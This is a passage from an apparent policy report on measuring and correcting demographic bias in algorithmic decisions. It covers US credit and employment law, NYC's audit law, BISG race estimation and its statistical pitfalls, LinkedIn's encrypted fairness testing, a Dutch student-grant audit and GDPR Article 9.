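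For most other consumer credit, by contrast, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. An application form may offer a choice of "Ms." or "Mr." only if it tells applicants the choice is optional. Age is not on the list, so a car-finance company can readily test its scoring model for bias against older applicants.

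The ban dates from a time when lenders required unmarried women to find a male co-signer, and regulators feared that a record of race would make discrimination easier. According to Bogen and colleagues, the Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulation at the time, twice considered letting lenders collect the data voluntarily. Supporters pointed out that mortgage lenders had recorded race for years without the predicted harm. The industry objected to the cost and warned that the questions might discourage minority applicants. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) kept the ban but added an exception for self-tests.

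A lender that uses the exception must tell applicants that answering is optional, that it is asking to monitor its compliance with the Act, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or their refusal to give one. If it intends to infer missing answers from an applicant's appearance or surname, it must disclose that too.

The results of a lender's self-test can be privileged, which means that neither a government agency nor an applicant can use them to prove a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* grants this privilege only if the lender designed the test specifically to check its compliance with the Act and the test produces information that the lender could not get from its existing loan files. If the test shows a probable violation, the lender must also correct it, for example by changing its policy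 and offering credit to people it wrongly turned down. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily gives the results to an agency, an applicant or the public, though it may share them with an outside auditor it has hired. The privilege does not apply in a case brought only under state law.

These conditions suit an older kind of test, in which a bank sends a Black and a white tester with matching finances to the same branch, better than they suit a test of a scoring model. For example, a car-finance company might ask applicants about their race and compare the answers with its model's decisions. The answers would be new information, but the decisions come from existing loan files, and a statistical analysis of such files is not privileged. It is uncertain whether the combined analysis would be privileged, so a cautious lawyer may advise against creating it. A company that published the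 results to earn outsiders' trust would also lose the privilege.

Lenders have therefore mostly estimated race from surnames and addresses. In 2022 the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a fair-lending group, asked for formal guidance on collecting race data for self-tests. Its *Statement on the Need for an Interpretive Rule* argued that lenders could use their own customers' answers about race to check how accurate the estimates were for those customers.

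Small business lending is slowly moving towards the mortgage model. A 2010 statute requires lenders to collect data on the race, ethnicity and sex of business owners who apply for credit, and the CFPB has now set the compliance date at 1 January 2028. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a May 2026 rule excluded agricultural loans, merchant cash advances and very small loans, and removed pricing and reasons for denial from the data lenders must collect. Analysts will be able to see whether covered lenders refuse women more often, but without pricing data they won't be able to see whether those lenders charge women more.

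### Employers, health care and technology platforms

Federal law gives employers a reason to keep demographic records. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination based on race, sex and several other attributes, and requires employers to keep records relevant to whether they have discriminated. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, federal agencies treat it as a sign of possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Many employers therefore attach a voluntary questionnaire about race and sex to the job application and keep the answers away from recruiters.

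A 1965 executive order required federal contractors to ask job applicants about race and sex, one of the duties that Bogen and colleagues described. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Contractors may still ask, and the answers are still useful for testing a hiring tool for bias, but fewer contractors are now required to ask.

Many health insurers once believed that collecting data on race was illegal, but the law was only unclear. Lawyers who examined the question concluded that civil rights law justified collecting the data, and insurers and hospitals began doing so to reduce racial differences in patients' health. Collection remains difficult because many patients don't trust insurers with the information and leave the question blank.

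Technology platforms that show job or housing advertisements have had the least guidance. Civil rights law does not clearly cover many of them. Bogen and colleagues observed that the easiest course for such a company is to collect no data that might reveal an embarrassing disparity.

### Federal agencies

The federal government has had similar trouble testing its own programmes. In January 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, studied ten agencies that handle large numbers of claims, among them the Social Security Administration, the tax authority (IRS), the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Department of Agriculture and the Patent and Trademark Office. None of the ten systematically collected demographic data linked to the results of its programmes.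 The researchers also reviewed the equity plans filed under the order, in which 21 of 25 agencies named a lack of demographic data as a problem.

Two statutes explain much of the difficulty federal agencies have in getting data on race. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency collect personal information only as its legal mandate requires, and restricts sharing or linking it with other agencies' records. An agency that knows who received a benefit therefore can't simply look up the recipients' race in another agency's files. The IRS said it would need a change in the law to link its records to Census data. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 makes it slow to add a question about race to a form, because the agency typically needs approval from the White House budget office and has to invite public comment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act added a third barrier for many farm loans and for the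 loans the government backed during the pandemic.

Some agencies collected bad data instead. When applicants for food assistance did not state their race, the officials processing their applications guessed it by looking at them, a practice called "visual observation". The Department of Agriculture ended this in 2022 according to the study's main account, though another passage gives 2021. In a 2019 farm aid programme, county office staff assigned race and sex by sight even though the department had banned the practice in 2011. Data minimisation, which Gupta and colleagues blame for such results, can't be the whole explanation, because Regulation B requires mortgage lenders to make the same kind of guess in order to get more data. Guessing serves neither privacy nor bias testing, because applicants have no say in what is recorded and the data are less reliable.

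The Social Security Administration worked with the Census Bureau to match its own records to population surveys, which showed that such linking is possible. Gupta and colleagues proposed faster approval for this kind of work, with access to the data limited to the team doing the assessment.

The requirement to carry out the assessments ended before most of these barriers were removed. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and a second order the same day told agencies to end their equity action plans. Two months later Trump ordered agencies to share data more freely to find waste and fraud. The Privacy Act had not changed, so a president's priorities evidently affect how hard agencies try to overcome the barriers it creates.

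### New York City's audit law

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. For each group, the auditor reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median.

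Suppose a tool screens 850 applicants, of whom 400 say they are white, 150 say they are Black and 300 leave the question blank. It selects 120 of the white applicants and 33 of the Black applicants.

White selection rate: 120 / 400 = 0.30

Black selection rate: 33 / 150 = 0.22

Impact ratio for Black applicants: 0.22 / 0.30 ≈ 0.73

The auditor leaves out the 300 who gave no answer and reports how many there were. The city does not let the auditor estimate the missing answers from names or addresses. Depending on those answers, the disparity among all applicants could be serious or almost nonexistent, even though the published ratio is 0.73. Suppose 200 of the 300 are white and 100 are Black, and the tool selected 60 of those white applicants, the same 30 percent as before. The ratio for everyone would be 0.57 if the tool selected 10 of the 100 Black applicants, and 0.97 if it selected 40.

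Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data (here, a group of 16 or fewer). An employer with too little data of its own can use test data or, in some circumstances, pooled data from other employers that use the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.73 can keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

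Few employers have published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers may have been complying, since some may not use automated hiring tools. The law also covers only tools that largely determine or override a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is exempt or breaking the law.

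The city's enforcement has not filled that gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints but received only two in two years. The low number is unsurprising, because a candidate who sees no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved.

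### State privacy laws

Most state privacy laws require a company to get a person's consent before processing sensitive data, which usually includes racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. These laws have a limited effect on bias testing because nearly all of them exclude job applicants and employees, and most exempt banks or the financial data they handle. California's law does cover applicants and employees, but it gives them a right to limit certain uses of sensitive data instead of requiring consent in advance. Many of the laws also allow internal research to improve or repair a product, which could plausibly include a bias test.

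Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to data processing since April 2026, is stricter. A company may collect or process sensitive data only where strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested, and the consumer's consent does not waive this requirement. Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether its model gives worse medical information to Black users. It can answer their questions without knowing their race, so it will struggle to show that asking about race is strictly necessary for the service.

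The Act has an exemption for self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination, but it is attached to a separate ban on using data in a discriminatory way. Read literally, a self-test does not count as discrimination, but the strict-necessity rule still applies to it. The exemption would still be useful for tests based on sex, which is not on Maryland's sensitive list. This weakens the argument that the legislature would hardly have written an exemption for self-tests while forbidding most of them. Until a court or the state's attorney general settles the point, the company would be safer testing the chatbot with invented users. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act imposes far more conditions, but it clearly allows the test.

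### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American companies have looked for bias largely because they could be liable for disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing such liability as far as the law allows. He reasoned in the order that companies facing lawsuits over statistical gaps will consider race in their decisions to close those gaps, which is itself discrimination. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. A month later the housing department proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation.

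The largest change for AI came in lending. In a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the CFPB declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. The new commentary, reproduced in the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies for race if someone designed or applied them with the intent to advantage or disadvantage a group. A machine-learning model can learn such a proxy from its training data without anyone intending it, and the rule does not cover that case.

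The bureau argues mainly from the statute's wording. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, but it lacks the broader language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims in employment and housing. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, replies that committee reports from the 1970s endorsed an "effects test" for credit, and that regulators of both parties applied one for almost fifty years. The text alone favors the bureau, though Congress apparently did intend an effects test. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Fair-housing campaigners sued in Washington in May 2026, and in October the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit, as Rouzer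 (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Both cases appear to be pending.

The federal government is also moving to stop collecting race and sex data from employers. Since 1966, larger employers have had to report each year how many workers of each sex and race they have in each broad type of job. On 21 July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 to propose ending those reports. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to balance their numbers, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). Her other reasons were that the reports are costly and may be unconstitutional, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. Critics say the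 commission would lose a tool for finding patterns of discrimination that no single worker can see. The law firm Ogletree notes that employers must still report until the commission adopts a final rule.

The reports count employees, not rejected applicants, so ending them would not directly stop anyone from auditing a hiring tool. But the proposal treats compulsory collection of demographic data as a racial classification, which a government must justify under the strictest standard in American constitutional law. If courts agreed, the mortgage rule could face the same challenge. The commission has also sent the White House a plan to withdraw its decades-old guidance on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths test.

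### What remains of the incentive to measure

Disparate-impact liability gave companies an incentive to look for disparities before a regulator did, but also an incentive to avoid putting what they found in writing. The federal retreat weakens both incentives. On an optimistic view, lenders will now test more freely because the CFPB will not use the results against them.

For most lenders that seems unlikely. Testing costs as much as before, but lenders no longer face a federal penalty for an unintended disparity, and the results could still come out in a state case. New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and other states can hold lenders liable for disparate impact under their own laws, and the self-test privilege does not cover cases brought only under those laws. A later administration could also reverse the rule, and the Act allows five years to sue.

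The rule may also have accidentally narrowed the self-test exception, which lets a lender ask about race only for a test designed to check its compliance with the Act. If the Act no longer covers disparate impact, a test that looks only for disparate impact arguably doesn't check compliance, and the lender may not be allowed to ask about race. A lender could argue that a statistical gap is evidence of possible intentional discrimination, which the Act still forbids. This argument is sensible, but a lender that relied on it to run a voluntary test would be taking a legal risk.

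According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule is likely to matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The federal incentive to test for bias has therefore weakened most in the markets where lenders were already forbidden to collect race and sex data. Employers have more reason to continue testing, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and workers can sue without the EEOC's help.

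Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies a new incentive to test for bias. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to complete annual impact assessments. Businesses criticised its breadth, cost and uncertainty (Byte Back, 2026). On 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops both the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the annual assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Companies will still have to keep records and disclose when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado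 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). A rejected job applicant may then learn that software played a part in the decision, but the new law will not require the employer to check whether that software rejects some groups more often than others.

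## Estimating group differences without asking people their group

A company that isn't allowed to ask people their race, or that gets too few answers, can estimate it from what it already knows about them. American lenders outside the mortgage market mostly do this. The estimates are often good enough to show that a system treats groups differently, but the measured size of that difference can be badly wrong. In Europe, estimating also protects a company from privacy law less than it might hope.

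### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it to study unequal care, and regulators later adopted it. The CFPB used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, and the bank settled for $98 million (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, 2019).

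BISG combines two public tables from the US Census. One shows how the people with each surname divide among six racial and ethnic groups, and the other shows where the members of each group live. For a particular person,

Pr(group | surname, place) ∝ Pr(group | surname) × Pr(place | group)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst works out the product for each group, then divides each product by their sum so the probabilities add up to 1.

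Suppose 60 percent of people with a given person's surname belong to group A and 40 percent to group B, and members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live in that person's area.

Group A: 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, and 0.60 / 1.80 ≈ 33 percent

Group B: 0.40 × 3 = 1.20, and 1.20 / 1.80 ≈ 67 percent

The surname alone pointed to group A, but with the address included, group B is twice as likely as group A. The formula assumes that surnames within a group do not vary with location, which is not quite true. For example, among Asian Americans, the surname Kim may be more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere, as Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*

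In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) tested BISG on a million voters in North Carolina, where nearly all voters have stated their race. With the most detailed addresses, the group BISG rated most probable was correct for 79.6 percent of them. Guessing "white" every time would do nearly as well, because about 71 percent of the voters are white. BISG's probabilities are more useful than its guesses because they are fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the people given a 70 percent chance of being white are white.

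### Why good probabilities can give a bad total

There are two common ways to turn these probabilities into a disparity. Thresholding assigns each person to a group if the probability is above some cut-off and drops everyone else. Weighting counts each person partly in every group, so the person in the example counts as a third of a member of group A and two thirds of a member of group B. The estimated approval rate for group j is then

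Σ pᵢⱼ yᵢ / Σ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i belongs to group j, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved that person and 0 if not.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger of thresholding with two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The richer one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poorer one has 30 of group A and 70 of group B. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true gap between the groups is 40 percentage points. Thresholding treats everyone in the richer neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poorer one as group B, which produces a gap of 100 points, while weighting gives the correct 40.

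Weighting works here because the lender treats neighbours alike. Suppose instead that it favours group A within each neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood | Group A approved | Group B approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 63 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 81 of 100 |
| Poorer | 12 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 19 of 100 |
| Both | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true gap is 50 points. The analyst knows only the last column and the share of each group in each neighbourhood, so weighting gives

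Group A: 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.19 ≈ 0.62

Group B: 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.19 ≈ 0.38

or a gap of about 25 points, half the true one. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since exactly 70 percent of the people in the richer neighbourhood belong to group A. But weighting credits each person with the neighbourhood's average result, so it misses any difference between neighbours from different groups. Thresholding errs in the other direction and gives 62 points.

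Chen and colleagues derived the general rule. In a large sample, the weighted estimate of a group's approval rate is off by

−E[Cov(membership, approval | surname, place)] / Pr(group)

The covariance measures whether members of the group do better than other people with the same surname and address. In the example it is 0.063 for group A in both neighbourhoods, and each group is half the population, so weighting puts group A's rate 12.6 points too low and group B's 12.6 points too high. Weighting understates the gap if the disadvantaged group does worse than others with the same surname and address, and overstates it if the group does better, perhaps because of a policy in its favour.

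Errors of this size occur in real data. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million mortgage applications with known race and estimated race from location alone. Thresholding overstated the racial gaps in approval, and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 percent made the overstatement worse and left 63 percent of applicants without a group. Thresholding mainly counted Black and Hispanic applicants who lived in heavily Black or Hispanic areas, and lenders approved them less often than Black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere.

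However, thresholding can also understate a gap. In McCartan and colleagues' North Carolina data, Black voters registered as Democrats at a rate 54.6 points higher than white voters. The estimated gap was 32.5 points with thresholding and 24.1 with weighting.

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE, which compares people with different surnames in the same area. Suppose that in one area 90 percent of the people named Washington are Black and 10 percent are white, while 10 percent of the people named Novak are Black and 90 percent are white. A lender approves 34 percent of the Washingtons and 66 percent of the Novaks. If the surname itself makes no difference, the approval rates for Black applicants (b) and white applicants (w) must satisfy

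0.9b + 0.1w = 0.34

0.1b + 0.9w = 0.66

so b is 0.30, w is 0.70 and the gap is 40 points. Weighting would have given about 26. BIRDiE extends this idea to thousands of surnames and many areas. In North Carolina it put the gap at 48.5 points, much closer to the truth.

BIRDiE assumes that surnames do not affect the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. The assumption fails if a lender discriminates by name, or if surnames reflect differences within a broad racial group, such as those between Indian and Vietnamese Americans. An analyst without true race labels can't check it.

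#### How much can the data settle?

Kallus and colleagues more cautiously calculate which disparities are consistent with the data without further assumptions. In the two-neighbourhood example, the lender approved 81 people in the richer neighbourhood, where 70 people belong to group A and 30 to group B, so between 11 and 30 of those approved belong to group B. In the poorer neighbourhood, between none and all 19 of those approved could belong to group B. The lender therefore approved between 11 and 49 of the 100 members of group B, and the gap in approval rates is between 2 and 78 percentage points.

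More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, but better predictors of race or of the lender's decisions could, as could further assumptions. Even so, the whole range is above zero, so the analyst can conclude that group A does better. In the paper's mortgage study, predicting race from location and income left a wide range of possible gaps. In a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race so well that the range was narrow.

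Weighting by the auditor's race probabilities is unbiased if the algorithm decides only from inputs the auditor knows and the probabilities take all of those inputs into account. Such an algorithm gives people with the same inputs the same result whatever their race. These probabilities are hard to estimate for most modern scoring models, because no census table gives the racial make-up of people with a particular surname, address, income and thirty other characteristics.

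### LinkedIn's encrypted test

LinkedIn uses AI to recommend jobs, rank content and help recruiters search for candidates. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests such systems for racial bias without keeping a record of each member's race.

About 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. This is too few for most tests, and those who answer differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, but the results reliably showed only the direction of a bias, not its size. The company also considered inferring race from members' stated affiliations. It dropped the idea because it did not want to assign anyone a race, according to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, who described an earlier version of the system. LinkedIn now combines the survey with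 BISG, and members can opt out.

Two teams take part. The testing team has the race data, and the product team has the results of the AI system under test. The testing team first falsifies some survey answers at random, a technique called randomised response. With k categories, it keeps a true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other categories, each equally likely. The number ε controls the privacy, and a smaller ε means more false answers. With six categories and ε = 2, the team would keep 7.39 / (7.39 + 5), or about 60 percent, of the true answers. Anyone who looked up a member's record would then have good reason to doubt it, while an analyst who knew the rate of false answers could still correct the totals. This is a form of differential privacy, which means adding measured random noise so that a result reveals little about any one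 person.

LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5, which falsifies only about 5 percent of answers. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak protection by itself and rely on the other safeguards as well. The testing team calculates BISG probabilities for members who did not answer the survey. It then slightly lowers the highest probabilities in the combined table, so that a near-certain value does not show who answered the survey. The two teams then exchange data as follows.

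1. The testing team encrypts each member's ID and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team adds its own encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own table of encrypted IDs and encrypted test results.
3. The testing team adds its encryption to the product team's IDs. The order of encryption makes no difference to the final code, so each member now has the same code in both tables. The testing team uses the codes to join the tables and then deletes the codes.
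4. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities, which it can no longer connect to particular members. It uses them to calculate weighted totals of the test results, which stay encrypted. This is possible because the encryption allows addition, and multiplication by a known number, without decryption.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

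Neither team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and test results together. The teams measure the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on about 1,000 random resamples of the data.

#### What LinkedIn found

To check the encrypted arithmetic, LinkedIn's engineers created 40,000 artificial ranked lists with known differences between neighbouring ranks. The system recovered these differences to within 0.0003, so the encryption barely reduces accuracy. This test does not show that the race estimates are accurate. LinkedIn compared those estimates with the survey answers and found that adding first names hardly helped. Leaving out addresses slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

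Osoba and colleagues report tests of two ranking systems. In the first, which ranks members, they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no sign that the system ranked either group unfairly low in the top six positions. In the second, which recommends items to members, they compared the quality of the recommendations for six groups and found no statistically significant differences.

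These results are reassuring about very large disparities, but less so about moderate ones. Many members have surnames and addresses that fit several groups, and they count towards the average for each of those groups, which pulls the averages together. The reported uncertainty leaves out errors in the race estimates. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, which can leave statistically significant differences unreported.

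LinkedIn also left residents of certain states out of the test because of local privacy laws. In the test of recommendations, every group's average was below 80 percent of the figure for the system's full test population. Osoba and colleagues think these exclusions are the most likely cause. The comparison between groups may still be sound for the people included, but it provides little evidence about the excluded residents.

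Most companies would find the system expensive to copy, because testing and debugging it cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable system run by one team. The design stops a curious employee from looking up a member's race, but both teams work for LinkedIn, so encryption can't stop the company from keeping the data if it later decides to.

### Meta and Airbnb

Meta built its Variance Reduction System after a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over biased ad delivery. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) reports that Meta introduced the system for housing ads in January 2023 and for job and credit ads later that year. The system uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of the people who have seen an ad, and adjusts delivery accordingly. Meta adds noise to the totals and relies on outside organisations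 to help with the computation. LinkedIn adds noise to each survey answer before combining it with anything else, and needs no outside partner.

Imana and colleagues could not tell whether Meta's system accounts for BISG's errors. If it doesn't, the system may stop adjusting while a real gap remains. Using simulated ads, they showed that outside auditors who ignore such errors can miss real bias, especially when the sample or the bias is small. They also cite a study of Uber users in which disparities calculated from estimated race were the wrong size but could still help show the direction of the real ones.

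Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often. An outside partner judges what race a host would probably perceive from each guest's name and photograph. Perceived race suits this question better than a BISG estimate, because a host who decides from a name and a photograph can only respond to how the guest appears. Airbnb protects the data with k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from several others.

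### The Dutch student-grant audit

The algorithm that inspired van Bekkum's example was audited for bias without labels for individual students' groups. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used it from 2012 to 2023 to decide which students to investigate for giving a false address. It gave students points for their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

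*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could have found the problem without any data on origin. The tool starts with all students in one cluster. It then repeatedly splits the cluster whose members' results vary most, to separate students the system often flags from those it rarely flags. To avoid mistaking chance for bias, the researchers formed the clusters from 80 percent of the students and tested the differences on the other 20 percent.

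The tool grouped 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. DUO's system had classed 3 percent of the students in one cluster as high risk, 19 percent in another and 50 percent in the third. The cluster with the highest rate contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. Using totals from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, the researchers estimated that 10, 17 and 41 percent of the students in the three clusters, in the same order, had a non-European background.

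The clusters therefore matched the group that had suffered discrimination. But the tool formed them from the same three characteristics that determined the points, so it mostly reproduced DUO's own rule. Anyone who read that rule would know that it singled out vocational students living near their parents. The statistics office supplied the link to migration background, and without that link the researchers would have found a difference in treatment but no evidence of ethnic discrimination. The tool would be more useful for a complex model whose rule nobody can read.

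The three characteristics had only 160 possible combinations, and two students with the same combination got the same points whatever their background. This is the favourable case in which weighting is unbiased. In principle, the statistics office's totals give the share of students with a non-European background in each combination, which is enough to calculate the disparity in risk classifications almost exactly, apart from rounding and the small groups that the office does not publish. These shares would not be enough to calculate the disparity at the next stage, because staff chose which students to investigate and could have treated two students with the same points differently.

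The audit also could not show whether the risk classifications were accurate, because DUO had checked the living arrangements of only 3,179 students. The researchers instead compared how often the system flagged students in each cluster.

### Does estimating avoid Article 9?

Estimated ethnicity may count as special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR even if nobody has disclosed their ethnicity. In a similar case in 2022, C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner counted as processing special category data. The name is not sensitive in itself, but it can reveal the person's sexual orientation. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests. These declarations could include a spouse's or partner's name, and an ethics commission published them online.

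Later judgments make the argument harder to defend. In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, the court said the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024, in case C-21/23, it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if it is only probable that the customer is the patient. A company that runs BISG is deliberately inferring ethnicity, so it can't easily defend itself by saying the result is uncertain or sometimes wrong.

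The law is still open to some argument, because none of these cases involved probabilities that a company calculated only to produce totals and then deleted. A court might decide that an estimate reveals too little to fall under Article 9 if it gives someone a 33 percent chance of belonging to one group and a 67 percent chance of belonging to another. But a company would be unwise to rely on that outcome when designing a testing programme. Storing a column of ethnicity probabilities next to customers' names almost certainly requires an exception to Article 9.

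Article 4a of the AI Act now provides such an exception, under strict conditions, whether a company asks people for the data or estimates it. Estimation has therefore lost much of its legal advantage. A regulator might still ask why a company collected people's ethnicity when it could have estimated it. The company could cite the evidence from North Carolina, where weighting estimated the gap at less than half its true size.

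The Dutch approach is more likely to avoid Article 9. An organisation that receives only totals for each combination of characteristics does not learn anyone's origin, if the groups are large enough and it does not attach the percentages to named people. The statistics office still has to process sensitive data, but it does so under its own legal powers.

Many countries lack the data for either method. BISG needs standard ethnic categories and detailed statistics on names and places. Osoba and colleagues doubt that it would work in the EU, where the relevant differences may concern migration, religion, or Roma or African descent, depending on the country. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes a newer version that does not need tables of names by race. It did as well as ordinary BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina, and was also used to predict religious sect in Lebanon. This version makes estimation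 technically possible in more places, but EU law protects religion as strictly as ethnic origin.

### Is the estimate itself a harm?

Some people object to any system that guesses their race, even for a good purpose. They may not have agreed to it, the guess may contradict how they see themselves, and a table of probable ethnicities would be dangerous if a hostile government or employer obtained it. The categories are also crude. For example, official US statistics have long counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt a separate category.

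LinkedIn responds by calculating only probabilities, never storing them in readable form and publishing only averages. Deleting the data quickly does protect members, because nobody can steal or misuse a table that no longer exists. The distinction between a probability and a label is less convincing. A member assigned a 95 percent probability of being Black would reasonably feel that LinkedIn had guessed their race, even if the guess existed for only a few minutes.

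A company could avoid the objection by asking people their group, which lets them describe themselves or refuse. But when LinkedIn asked, few members answered. Relying on those answers alone would leave most of the bias unmeasured, which would mostly harm the minorities whom the objection is meant to protect. For a one-off test that produces only averages, the benefit of estimating people's groups probably outweighs the harm if the company tells people and lets them opt out. The case for estimating is much weaker if the company keeps the estimates or uses them to decide how to treat someone.

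The errors also affect some people more than others. BISG will usually assign a high probability of being white to a Black family with a common English surname in a mostly white suburb. If that family gets a loan, the approval raises the estimated approval rate for white applicants. If a lender rejects the family because of its race, BISG attributes most of the rejection to white applicants, so the estimate largely misses the discrimination.

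## Correcting a measured bias without unlawful different treatment

A company measures a disparity using group labels, which it either asks people for or estimates. Most ways of correcting the disparity use those labels again, and the more directly a correction uses them, the more it resembles disparate treatment (in the EU, direct discrimination). The most precise correction, a separate pass mark for each group, is illegal for American employers and hard to defend in Europe.

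### One hiring tool, four corrections

The screening tool in the earlier example passes 100 of 200 male applicants and 60 of 200 female applicants, so women pass at 0.6 times the rate of men. Everyone who scores at least 60 points gets an interview, and 125 of the 160 people interviewed could do the job well. The employer wants to keep the number of interviews at 160 and has four options.

1. *Better data.* The employer finds that the tool rewards unbroken employment, which counts against people who took time off to raise children. It replaces that information with the results of a short practical test.
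2. *A search for another model.* It trains many models on the data it already has. Among those that find as many capable applicants as the old model, it picks the one with the smallest gap.
3. *Group labels in training.* It trains a model with a penalty for mistakes and a further penalty for any gap between the pass rates of men and women. The finished model does not receive an applicant's sex.
4. *Separate pass marks.* It keeps the old scores but requires 65 points from men and 55 from women.

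| Correction | Men passed | Women passed | Ratio | Capable applicants passed | What the employer uses sex for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 125 | Measuring the gap |
| Better data | 92 | 68 | 0.74 | 131 | Finding the cause |
| Search | 88 | 72 | 0.82 | 125 | Choosing between finished models |
| Labels in training | 84 | 76 | 0.90 | 124 | Shaping the model |
| Separate pass marks | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 123 | Deciding about each applicant |

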